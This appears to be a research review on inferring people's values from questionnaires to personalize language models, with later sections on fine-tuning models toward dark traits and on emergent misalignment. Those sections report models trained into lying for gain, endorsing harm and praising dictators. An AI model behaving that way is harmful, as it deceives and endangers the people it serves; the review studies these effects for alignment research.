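Here *g* is the group, *n* is its number of question-and-option examples, and the first *m* of them are the context. Example *i* has embedding $x_i$ and group score $y_i^g$, and $p_\theta$ is the transformer's probability for that score. Because *m* varies between training steps, the transformer learns to work with a few context examples or many. Its predictions also don't depend on their order, which is desirable for survey answers.

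The transformer then needs no further training for a new group. Given 15 or 20 examples of the group's scores, it predicts the others. The researchers tested this on 22 groups of Americans from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, leaving some groups out of training each time. On average, the similarity between predicted and actual answers was 7.1% higher than with the best alternative on OpinionQA, and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA. The best alternative on OpinionQA was to fine-tune the language model itself to make predictions from examples in its prompt. On GlobalOpinionQA, this fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long as training the transformer.

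The method also predicted individuals' answers better than competing methods did. For 100 people in each of 15 polls, it used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18.

However, the seven baselines don't include the average answer of the training groups. That would be a strong baseline, since Americans of different incomes or education levels agree on many questions. The groups in OpinionQA also overlap. A Hindu graduate counts towards both "Hindus" and "college graduates", so a group left out of training still contains people whose answers were used in training.

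The experiments did not change the language model's output, unlike the later work with SubPOP, which trained the model directly. Zhao, Dang and Grover suggest using the predicted scores as a reward for choosing responses or training the model, but they tested only multiple-choice answers.

### How VISTA turns answers into a profile

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) also uses the inferred values to change what a language model answers and writes. An encoder network first summarizes the statements a person has chosen as a profile *z* of 32 numbers, which have no meaning assigned in advance. For each number, the encoder gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. The profile follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

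A second network, the decoder, takes the profile and the text of an answer option and returns a score. For a question with two options, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between their scores into the probability of each answer. Because the decoder uses the option's text, it can also score statements that weren't in the training data.

The encoder and decoder learn together by predicting answers that the encoder hasn't seen. Their loss has three parts:

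$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{swap}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}}$ is high when the decoder gives a low probability to the person's actual answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps profiles close to a standard normal distribution, which stops the encoder from producing overly certain profiles from little evidence. β and $\lambda_{\text{swap}}$ are the weights of the second and third parts.

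The third part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$, is meant to prevent collapse, a known failure in which the encoder's output doesn't depend on the person and the decoder predicts the population's usual answers. For each respondent, Xu and colleagues create an artificial one who gives the opposite answer to every two-option question. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ pushes the two profiles towards opposite means with equal uncertainty, so the encoder's output has to change with the answers.

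An encoder trained on everyone may still fit a particular person badly. VISTA therefore adjusts each new profile in 100 small steps to solve

$$\mu_u^{\star} = \arg\min_{\mu}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}}(D_u;\mu,\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\mu-\mu_{u,0}\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $D_u$ is the person's known answers, θ is the decoder's weights and $\mu_{u,0}$ is the encoder's first estimate. The last term, with weight λ, penalizes moving far from that estimate. This matters most when there are only a few answers, which many different profiles could explain.

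The researchers chose 32 numbers because it was the only size at which every trial run converged, meaning that its loss fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. Those losses can't be for new answers, because the final model gets 21% of new World Values Survey answers wrong. Each time, it gives the true answer a probability below 50%, and these errors alone would put the average loss at about 0.15 or more. The trials may have scored answers that the encoder had already seen, in which case they are weak evidence of which size predicts best.

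### How the profile changes a language model

VISTA uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces settings for another network, to connect the profile to Llama 3 8B, whose own weights stay frozen. For multiple-choice questions, the hypernetwork turns the profile into a steering vector, which VISTA adds to the language model's activations at layer 10 for every token. All the vectors have the same length, so they differ between people only in direction, whereas Personality Activation Search also tunes the steering strength for each person. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the steered model gives a higher probability to the letter of the person's actual answer.

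For free text, the hypernetwork instead produces a soft prefix of 16 vectors. The model processes these before the prompt as it would words, although they don't correspond to any. Training first uses SFT on texts that suit the profile. For opinion questions, the decoder predicts which side the person would take, and the training target is an explanation by another respondent who took that side. A form of DPO then contrasts explanations of similar length for opposite sides. Half of its loss uses the person's profile, and the other half trains the model's responses for people in general.

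### Results against prompts, averages and other people's profiles

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on three datasets. The first contains World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, 848 of whom were reserved for the final test. The second, PrimeX, contains answers from 858 Americans to 30 questions on subjects such as medicine and risk, and 18 on general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe. In the third, simulated users choose between descriptions of food according to how much they like spicy and vegetarian dishes. Their choices are partly random, so even predictions based on their exact tastes would be right only 66% of the time.

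For the two surveys, the researchers reduced scales to two sides, so "strongly agree" and "slightly agree" count as the same answer. The table shows how often each method predicted a new answer correctly:

| Method | World Values Survey | PrimeX | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered Llama, own profile | 64.9% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| Steered Llama, average profile | 63.3% | 60.9% | 50.4% |
| Steered Llama, another person's profile | 62.6% | 58.0% | 49.4% |
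| Own answers in the prompt | 62.3% | 62.9% | 51.9% |
| Another person's answers in the prompt | 60.4% | 60.2% | 49.4% |
| Decoder alone, own profile | 78.9% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| Decoder alone, no personal information | 72.7% | 61.5% | 49.7% |

VISTA's clear success is on food, where it gets most of the possible gain and the prompt hardly helps. But the simulated users there have only two tastes to discover, and they choose by the same kind of formula as the decoder's. Real people are harder to predict, and knowing the person adds only 1.6 points to the steered model's accuracy on the World Values Survey and 2.4 points on PrimeX. VISTA's 0.4-point lead over the prompt on PrimeX is within the margin of error.

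The World Values Survey result looks even weaker compared with simpler methods. Always giving the most common answer would be right about 73% of the time, 8 points more than the steered model with the person's own profile. The decoder alone is right 78.9% of the time. Most of the information in the profile is therefore lost when it is passed to Llama, and anyone who only wants to predict survey answers would do better without the language model.

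Average accuracy also doesn't show who benefits. On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points when the person disagreed with the majority, but lowered it by 3.7 points when they agreed. Even after the improvement, the model correctly predicted only 24.4% of minority views.

The researchers report that on the World Values Survey, prompting with a person's own answers instead of someone else's lowered accuracy by 3.5 points overall, but the main results table shows a 1.8-point gain for the same comparison. The claim that VISTA has a much better balance of gains and losses than prompting is therefore doubtful for that survey.

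The steering vectors differ mainly along a scale that runs roughly from secular to religious and traditional views. The steered model's answers placed new respondents on this scale in a similar order to their real answers, with a correlation of 0.73. A model can get this order right and still get many individual answers wrong.

Knowing the person had only a small effect on free text. For 686 people from PrimeX, another language model judged which side each generated text took. Using the person's profile instead of the average one made the text match their survey answer 1.2 percentage points more often. VISTA beat the unsteered model and all the prompts by 2.7 to 4.3 points. More than half of its lead over the unsteered model therefore came from a prefix that makes the model take a side, whoever the user is.

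The prefix did reduce odd references to the person's general beliefs about the world, which appeared in 77.6% of the prompted model's texts and 0.9% of those written with VISTA.

### Choosing the next question

A profile with uncertainty can also guide which question to ask next. Suppose we want to predict Ana's view on divorce before she has answered anything. Five of the eight people in the first table said yes to that statement, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty (a 50–50 split would leave 1 bit). If we ask her about religion, a "no" leaves no uncertainty in this small table, and a "yes" leaves 0.81 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected uncertainty after asking is 0.41 bits, a reduction of 0.55 bits. Asking about obedience or trust would reduce it by only 0.05 bits.

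This is expected information gain. For a possible question *q* and a target question *t*, it is

$$G(q) = H(y_t \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y_q}\big[H(y_t \mid D, y_q)\big]$$

where *D* is the answers so far, $y_q$ and $y_t$ are the answers to the two questions, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits. With several target questions, we can average the gain over them.

The simpler rule of asking whichever question has the least predictable answer wouldn't work here, because the statements about religion, obedience and trust each split the eight people four to four. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) makes the same distinction, but measures how much an answer would reveal about the hidden profile that links a person's preferences. VISTA instead measures how much an answer would help predict the target answers, so it doesn't ask about parts of the profile that don't affect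 them. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) had already tested information gain for predicting target answers. On three datasets, its predictions kept improving as the system asked more questions, whereas choosing questions by text similarity didn't always help.

To estimate the gain, VISTA draws 64 possible profiles that fit the answers so far and predicts how a person with each profile would answer. It asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates the profile and repeats. It stops when the highest expected gain among the remaining questions falls below a set fraction of the first question's expected gain. The researchers set this fraction using a separate group of respondents.

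### What eight questions achieve

The standard method for shortening questionnaires is computerized adaptive testing. The version in Xu and colleagues' comparison places each person on a single scale, asks the item that is most informative about their position, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. The table shows where each method stopped and how much of the improvement from the complete set of questions it kept:

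| Data | VISTA: questions asked | VISTA: gain kept | Adaptive testing: questions asked | Adaptive testing: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 | 94% | 6.7 of 131 | 31% |
| PrimeX | About 8 of 33 | 63% | Nearly 10 of 33 | 58% |
| Food | 14.7 of 20 | 96% | 10.0 of 20 | 93% |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA kept 94% of the gain with 6% of the questions. A single question gave 44% of the gain, and two gave 70%. At the usual survey pace, eight questions would take about two minutes. Thousands of other people still have to answer the long version first, so the saving applies only to new users.

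The 94% is a share of a small improvement. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of adaptive testing, which implies that using all 131 answers improved accuracy by only about 3 points.

The figures for adaptive testing are also inconsistent. In the main text, the best stopping rule kept 42.2% of the gain on the World Values Survey, but in the appendix, the highest figure for any number of questions tested is 34.8%. Adaptive testing kept 33.5% after one question and 21.5% after five, so its predictions didn't improve with more answers.

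This suggests that the main problem was the prediction model rather than the choice of questions. A single scale can work well for a maths exam, but it can't capture views on religion, immigration, science and trust together. Existing adaptive tests that measure several traits at once would be a fairer comparison. On PrimeX, the two methods were about equally good. On food, adaptive testing stopped earlier and achieved nearly the same share of its own total gain as the other method did, but that total was smaller.

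### Chiron and withheld answers

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a much larger model trained on many questionnaires at once. The researchers adapted the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the records of about 192,000 people and over a million answers or choices. A record can contain questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts.

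Chiron learns to estimate 109 traits and other characteristics, and to predict a person's specific answers. For the trait scores, the model sees some of a person's answers, and Ye and colleagues calculate the correct score from other items that they withheld. This prevents the model from simply adding up the answers in front of it. The score for trait *c* comes from

$$s_c(p) = a_c\,\phi\big(\phi(h_p)-\mu\big)^{\top}\phi(v_c) + b_c$$

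Here $h_p$ is the model's internal activation after it has read person *p*'s record, and φ rescales a vector to length 1. The vector μ is the average over people, so subtracting it leaves what distinguishes this person. $v_c$ is a learned direction for the trait, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ convert the result to the right scale. Training penalizes the squared difference between this score and the score from the withheld items. It also penalizes low probabilities for the person's withheld answers.

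Across 29 datasets, Chiron predicted 50.4% of withheld answers correctly, compared with 39.3 to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and it was the most accurate model on 28 of them. On four questionnaires left out of the answer-prediction training, its accuracy fell to 39.1%, against at most 37.0% for the others. Most of its advantage therefore seems to depend on having seen other people answer the same questionnaire. Three of those four questionnaires were in the data for the trait scores, however, so they weren't entirely new to Chiron.

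The comparison includes only language models, which may not be hard to beat, since GPT-4o did worse than a majority vote in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Comparing Chiron with a regression, or with predictions based on the most similar respondents' answers, would better test whether its size is justified.

"Behaviour" in the paper's title mostly means more questionnaire answers. Of the 29 sets, 23 are questionnaires or attitude surveys, five ask for labels such as an author's mental health condition, and one asks about habits and views mentioned in blogs. In one demonstration, the researchers made a person's habits more organized, and Chiron's prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 out of 5. The increase is plausible, but nobody checked it against a real person whose habits had changed.

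### Predicting answers and giving people responses they prefer

A correctly predicted opinion, like Ana's ratings of herself, may not show what the person wants from an assistant. One PrimeX respondent thought that providing retirement income wasn't the federal government's job. VISTA's text for that person, "They have no business being involved in retirement income," matches this view, so it counts as a success. But if the same person asked an assistant about pensions, they might want figures, or the best arguments on both sides.

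Participants in the PRISM survey first rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in an AI. They then talked to language models and rated the replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether the importance ratings help predict the reply ratings. This is a more direct test than predicting from personality or values, and should be easier, since the questions are about AI replies.

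A model trained on other participants' ratings, with no information about the individual, correctly predicted which of two replies a participant rated higher 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues added participants' stated priorities in four ways, but none produced a detectable improvement, and the largest gain was 0.02 percentage points. Improving the model for people in general added 1.11 points.

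One reason is that the survey didn't ask about length or formatting, although longer replies and those with lists and headings got higher ratings. People's comments on specific replies were more useful than their survey answers. Adding these comments improved prediction by 0.13 points, the largest gain from any personal information. For example, people who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave less weight to length. An assistant may therefore do better to ask "Do you like short answers?" than "How important is creativity to you?"

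Participants who said they cared more about a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants found strong in it. But this was a weak tendency across many people, and it didn't help predict one person's choice between two replies. Participants' own ratings of other replies didn't improve the predictions either, because most participants had only about six conversations.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the same people back two years later to judge models made for them. They talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Most versions used the 8-billion-parameter model, but some participants got a 70-billion-parameter one for the version with a personal prompt.

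| Version | Average rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with learned settings for each person | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model with a description of the person in its prompt | −3.6 |

The personal settings added only about 1.5 points, although they came from people's judgments of actual replies, which are closer to the goal than questionnaire answers. The description in the prompt contained either demographic facts or a summary that also drew on the person's stated wishes and past ratings. Shorter replies caused much of the poor result with these descriptions, so that result doesn't prove that the descriptions were wrong.

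Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and the four conversations, and asked it to rank them as that person would. It identified the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases, so there was still much room for better predictions.

When asked which ways of personalizing an assistant they would accept, participants preferred methods based on their stated wishes or their ratings of replies. Inferring their psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable options.

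## How a few dozen answers can change a model broadly

The methods that predict a person's values need thousands of respondents to learn which answers go together. A language model may already have learned some of these patterns from training text about schemers, braggarts and bullies. A few dozen answers could then be enough to make it behave like one of them, even on subjects the questionnaire doesn't mention. Lulla and colleagues tested this with target answers on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so their study can show how strong a signal questionnaire answers are, but not whether real people's answers are good data.

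### Dark and light versions

The training sets had 36 items on Machiavellianism, 40 on narcissism and 64 on psychopathy, or 140 when combined. Lulla and colleagues trained "dark" versions of each model on the highest-scoring answers and "light" versions on the opposite answers to the same items. Each model had eight versions, one dark and one light for each trait and for the combined set. They did this with seven models, which gave 56 fine-tuned versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items, so the GPT models were trained on fewer items.

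The researchers changed some items so that half of the target answers were "strongly agree" and half were "strongly disagree". Otherwise, a model could have learned to agree with everything.

Each model took every test five times. The 318 human participants took the same tests, so the researchers could check whether dark traits correlate with the same choices in people and models. The significance tests treat every run as a separate observation, although five runs of one model largely repeat each other. The effective sample is closer to seven models, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

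### Scores on a questionnaire with different items

The Short Dark Triad shares no items with the training sets. The table gives the average scores of the dark versions on its scale from 1 to 5:

| Training items | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
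| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

So the models didn't just memorize answers. The 36 Machiavellianism items raised two of the three scores more than all 140 items did, so using more items didn't always produce a larger effect.

Training on items for one trait also changed the others. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it had learned, partly because the untuned models already scored highest there. But all four versions rose most from their starting scores on psychopathy and least on narcissism, including the one that had learned only narcissism items. Machiavellianism items even raised psychopathy more than psychopathy items did.

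The questionnaires may partly explain the broad change. According to *Reimagining malevolence*, psychologists have long disputed whether Machiavellianism can be distinguished from psychopathy in people. If the items can't separate the two in people, they probably can't in a model. The training sets also contained no examples of what should stay the same. Nie and colleagues included such examples, and their training had more selective effects.

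### Empathy, harm and lies

On an empathy questionnaire, the dark versions' answers described someone who understands other people's feelings but doesn't share them. One scale measures pleasure in others' suffering, with higher scores meaning less pleasure. Training on Machiavellianism items lowered the average score on this scale from 4.64 to 2.39. The score for recognizing feelings barely changed (3.62 before and 3.63 after), and training on narcissism items raised it to 4.16.

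In the other tests, the model had to make decisions. Some moral dilemmas involved harm that was wrong both by strict moral rules and by its consequences, while others involved harm that broke a rule but prevented something worse. In a separate game, the model was given the payoffs of two options and sent a message to a player who didn't know them. It could lie for its own gain or send an honest message that helped the other player.

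| | Untuned | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed harm that both standards reject | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| Endorsed harm when the standards conflict | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Lied for gain | 34% | 48% | 54% | 51% | 48% |
| Sent an honest, helpful message | 80% | 74% | 60% | 67% | 77% |

These questions had only two possible answers, so random answering could explain some of the results. A model that answered at random would lie half the time and endorse half of the harmful actions. The dark versions' figures are all close to 50% for lying, and most are close to 50% for harm that both standards reject. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models had become worse at following instructions. But random answers can't explain the second row, where the figures moved away from 50%, or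 the questionnaire scores that went past the middle of the scale.

Lulla and colleagues argue that the models reproduced the behaviour of people with the same traits, but their human evidence for narcissism is weak. They fitted a regression to 277 people with complete data, and it predicted new people's narcissism slightly worse than always guessing the average would have. They still use it to argue that lying and recognizing feelings are associated with narcissism in people, as they are in the models. The regression for psychopathy was much better, accounting for about 54% of the variation.

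### What the light versions did

The light versions matter more to anyone who wants to use questionnaire answers to improve a model. They averaged 1.89 on the Short Dark Triad, compared with 2.51 for the untuned models across the three traits. Lulla and colleagues use 2.73 as the untuned figure, but that is the score for Machiavellianism alone. The fall was therefore about 0.6 points, roughly half the rise in the combined dark version. Nie and colleagues also found that lowering a widely approved value was easier than raising it.

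Lulla and colleagues call this "bidirectional control", but their text gives no figures for the light versions on empathy, harm or lies. The questionnaire scores show that light training can make a model describe itself as kinder and more modest, but not that it makes the model act that way.

The answers with the lowest possible score don't describe the best character for an assistant. A model trained on these light answers learns to reject being assertive and wanting to lead, and to agree with always following authority. One item on the Machiavellianism questionnaire is that people with incurable diseases should be able to choose a painless death. Agreement raises the score, so light training teaches the model to strongly disagree, even if the designer only wanted an honest assistant.

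A follow-up paper, *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), gives another reason to check the light versions' moral choices. Berg and Lulla steered Llama 3.3 70B instead of fine-tuning it, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Turning up three features linked to dark traits raised endorsement of harm that both standards reject from 20% to 48%. Turning the same features down also raised it, to 40%, and increased narcissism instead of reducing it. Almost any strong disturbance may therefore change a model's answers to the dilemmas. If the light versions of Lulla and colleagues also endorsed more harm than the untuned models, the 44.3% for the dark version would be weak evidence about its character.

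### Selecting a character

Lulla and colleagues favor the explanation that the models already contained these personalities and the training activated them. In February 2026, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a general form of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional villains and robots, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training a model on an answer to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

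Choosing among known characters takes far less data than building one. Suppose the model at first considers two characters, the usual assistant and a schemer, and each target answer is evidence about which of them is speaking. If the answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are independent once we know the character, the odds after *n* answers are

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(\text{assistant}\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{assistant})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(a_i\mid\text{schemer})}{P(a_i\mid\text{assistant})}$$

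If the starting odds of the schemer are 1 to 999 and each answer is twice as likely to come from the schemer, ten answers multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. After 36 answers, the odds are nearly 69 million to 1 in favor of the schemer. Real items overlap, so each answer adds less evidence than this, and fine-tuning doesn't actually carry out the calculation. But the example shows how a few dozen answers could be enough to change a model broadly.

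The main evidence for character selection comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a larger set. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the same code as material for a security course. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts hadn't expected such a result, and that a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA, is enough to produce the effect. In an interview that Qureshi summarizes, Owain Evans, whose group discovered the effect, says that stronger models are more vulnerable to it. That is a reason to take the results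 on dark traits seriously even though the models in the study are now old.

Marks and colleagues argue that the security course matters because it changes what the code reveals about its author. Somebody who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, but somebody who writes flawed code on request is only being helpful. This reasoning creates a problem for Lulla and colleagues, who told the model that it simulates personality profiles for research and should behave accordingly. If the models also received this instruction during the tests, they were partly doing as they were told. The paper doesn't make clear whether the instruction was used in the tests, or whether the untuned models received it too.

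Other work has looked for characters in the model's activations. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it expresses a trait, such as being evil, and when it expresses the opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted such vectors from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. These early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, so at least some traits are present long before fine-tuning.

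*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether misalignment depends on such directions. Nadaf found a few directions in Qwen2.5 14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then stopped the model from using them while it trained on harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from learning from that data in general. In the same model, training on insecure code didn't produce more misaligned answers than training on the version presented as teaching material, contrary to the original finding.

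Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model takes on a generally evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the further a question was from the training data in the untuned model's activations, the less harmful the answers were (an average correlation of −0.73). Rewriting the training data in another format, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Models prompted to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harmfulness. The character theory could explain these results if training selects a character only for situations similar to the training data, but it would then predict much less.

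*Story Imprinting* (2026) adds that models pick up arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, which hardly fit any character from pretraining. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

### Learning a way of answering scales

The dark versions may instead have learned how to fill in questionnaires. The simplest such habit would be always agreeing or always choosing a particular number. The study is good evidence against that habit, because the target answers were balanced and the light versions moved the other way on the same items.

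A more plausible habit is to choose whatever a well-behaved assistant would avoid. This would raise the dark-trait scores, lower the empathy scores and make the model endorse harm and lie, even if it had no coherent character. The stable scores for recognizing feelings are some evidence against this habit, since being good at reading people sounds like a virtue. The combined version's share of honest, helpful messages is also some evidence against it, since it fell only from 80% to 77%. The narcissism version's share, 60%, fits the habit better.

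Changing the subject from personality to moral dilemmas doesn't rule out this habit, because the models still answered every test with a number, as in the training data. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that the effect would be weaker on ordinary requests. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) similarly finds that how far a trained persona spreads to new domains can often be predicted from how strongly it shows in the training domain. A good test would be to ask the dark versions open-ended questions, such as how to split an inheritance with a sibling, and have people judge the advice without knowing which model wrote it.

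Berg and Lulla provide some evidence that a model's questionnaire scores can change while its choices in scenarios barely change. They compared the three features from their main experiment with three others, found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic". The first set raised the score on the Short Dark Triad from 2.56 to 3.31, and the second raised it to 2.96. They also scored the model's choices in 12 short scenarios about things like taking credit for a team's work, using a five-point scale. The first set raised this score from 1.38 to 2.15, while the score with the second set was 1.33.

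They had found the first set by comparing the model's activations on two- or three-sentence answers given in a dark character and in a kind one. Bare answers of "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree" showed no useful contrast, yet Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned on almost exactly this format. Training can still extract more from such answers than comparing activations does, but adding a short explanation to each answer might make questionnaire data more informative.

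Steering and fine-tuning also gave different results for deception. Berg and Lulla found no change in the message game and conclude that deception may be separate from exploitation. The game is poor evidence for this, because Llama gave the same responses even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. Two of the 12 scenarios also concern deception and are more useful, because Llama's answers to them must have changed with the prompt for the average to reach 4.83 out of 5. Steering didn't change those answers. If deception and exploitation are separate, a questionnaire on Machiavellianism may change only one of them.

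### Training on choices and testing with questionnaires

If a model has a character that governs both its choices and its self-descriptions, training it on choices should change its questionnaire answers. Milano and Marocco (May 2026) tested this with depression and paranoia in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. For each condition, a language model wrote 1,000 everyday scenarios, such as an invitation to a party, and gave each one two healthy and two unhealthy reactions. Milano and Marocco then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to output the number of an unhealthy reaction.

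They then measured how much probability the models gave to the more severe answers on a standard depression inventory and to suspicious answers on a paranoia scale. The results for Qwen include two useful controls, one trained on random choices and one trained on negative reactions that weren't based on either condition:

| Training choices | Depression inventory | Paranoia scale |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
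| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative | 0.82 | 0.66 |

On the depression inventory, training on depressed choices had hardly more effect than training on negative ones, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. The two models differ clearly only on the paranoia scale, where the model trained on depressed choices changed little, so it had learned something narrower than negativity. The paranoid model's low score on the depression inventory also shows that it hadn't just learned to prefer certain digits. These effects are more specific than any in the study of dark traits, perhaps because withdrawal and suspicion are easier to tell apart than Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

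Training on the random control's meaningless choices more than doubled both scores compared with healthy training, so some of the change in a fine-tuned model can come from the disruption of fine-tuning rather than the content of the answers. Lulla and colleagues had no such control, so their results may include this effect.

The effect extended beyond digits. When Milano and Marocco had the models complete "I feel", the most likely word was "grateful" after healthy training and "tired" after depressed training. The training choices already contained feelings, though Milano and Marocco argue that the models had learned only from behaviour and produced the matching feelings on their own. One option for the party was "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway." A model that learns to choose this learns to endorse a depressed thought as well as staying at home, which is close to what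 the inventory measures.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studies models fine-tuned into misalignment on data that isn't about the models themselves. It reports that these models describe themselves as less aligned, and that their self-descriptions change again after further training improves their behavior.

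## How questionnaire answers compare with large preference corpora

Lulla and colleagues changed how models judged moral dilemmas with only a few dozen target answers, but those models already worked as assistants. Developers usually get models to that point with the help of preference corpora, which hold thousands or millions of judgments on written replies. Questionnaires and corpora also differ in what people are judging, and this matters at least as much as the differences in size and cost that advocates of questionnaires tend to focus on.

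### What the corpora contain

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

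Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type any request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024. That averages fewer than three per person, so the data reveals a lot about what people ask but very little about any one voter. The site, renamed LMArena, later released 140,000 conversations with labels for maths, coding, creative writing and instruction-following (LMArena, 2025). By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

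*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links a survey to conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Participants rated the replies with a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, which comes to about £10.50 per person and £2 per conversation.

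Community Alignment's annotators chose among four replies instead of two. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Preference data can also come from votes that people have already cast. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each question they drew two answers at random and marked the one with more net votes as preferred. Forum users, not models, wrote the answers, and a voter may have read only one of the two.

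| Corpus | Comparisons | People | Comparisons per person | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 or 143 | Over 1,000 on average | Paid crowdwork |
| Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 on average | Free use of the models |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | £9 an hour |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) | $28–90 an hour |
| WorldPM | 15 million | Forum voters | Unknown | None |

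The first row has two figures for the number of people because *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists 115 annotators for HH-RLHF and Chiang and colleagues list 143. Chiang and colleagues also list 338,704 conversations, exactly twice the number of comparisons in the table, presumably because they counted both versions of each conversation.

### Where "3 million sentences" comes from

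*Llama 2* (2023) lists 2,919,326 comparisons, and the average example is nearly 600 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Meta's own annotators supplied 1,418,091 of the comparisons, another 1,038,480 came from StackExchange, and the rest came from HH-RLHF and other public datasets. Zhu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a model like Llama 2 takes around 3 million sentences to align, since the data consists of comparisons and the average example is much longer than a sentence.

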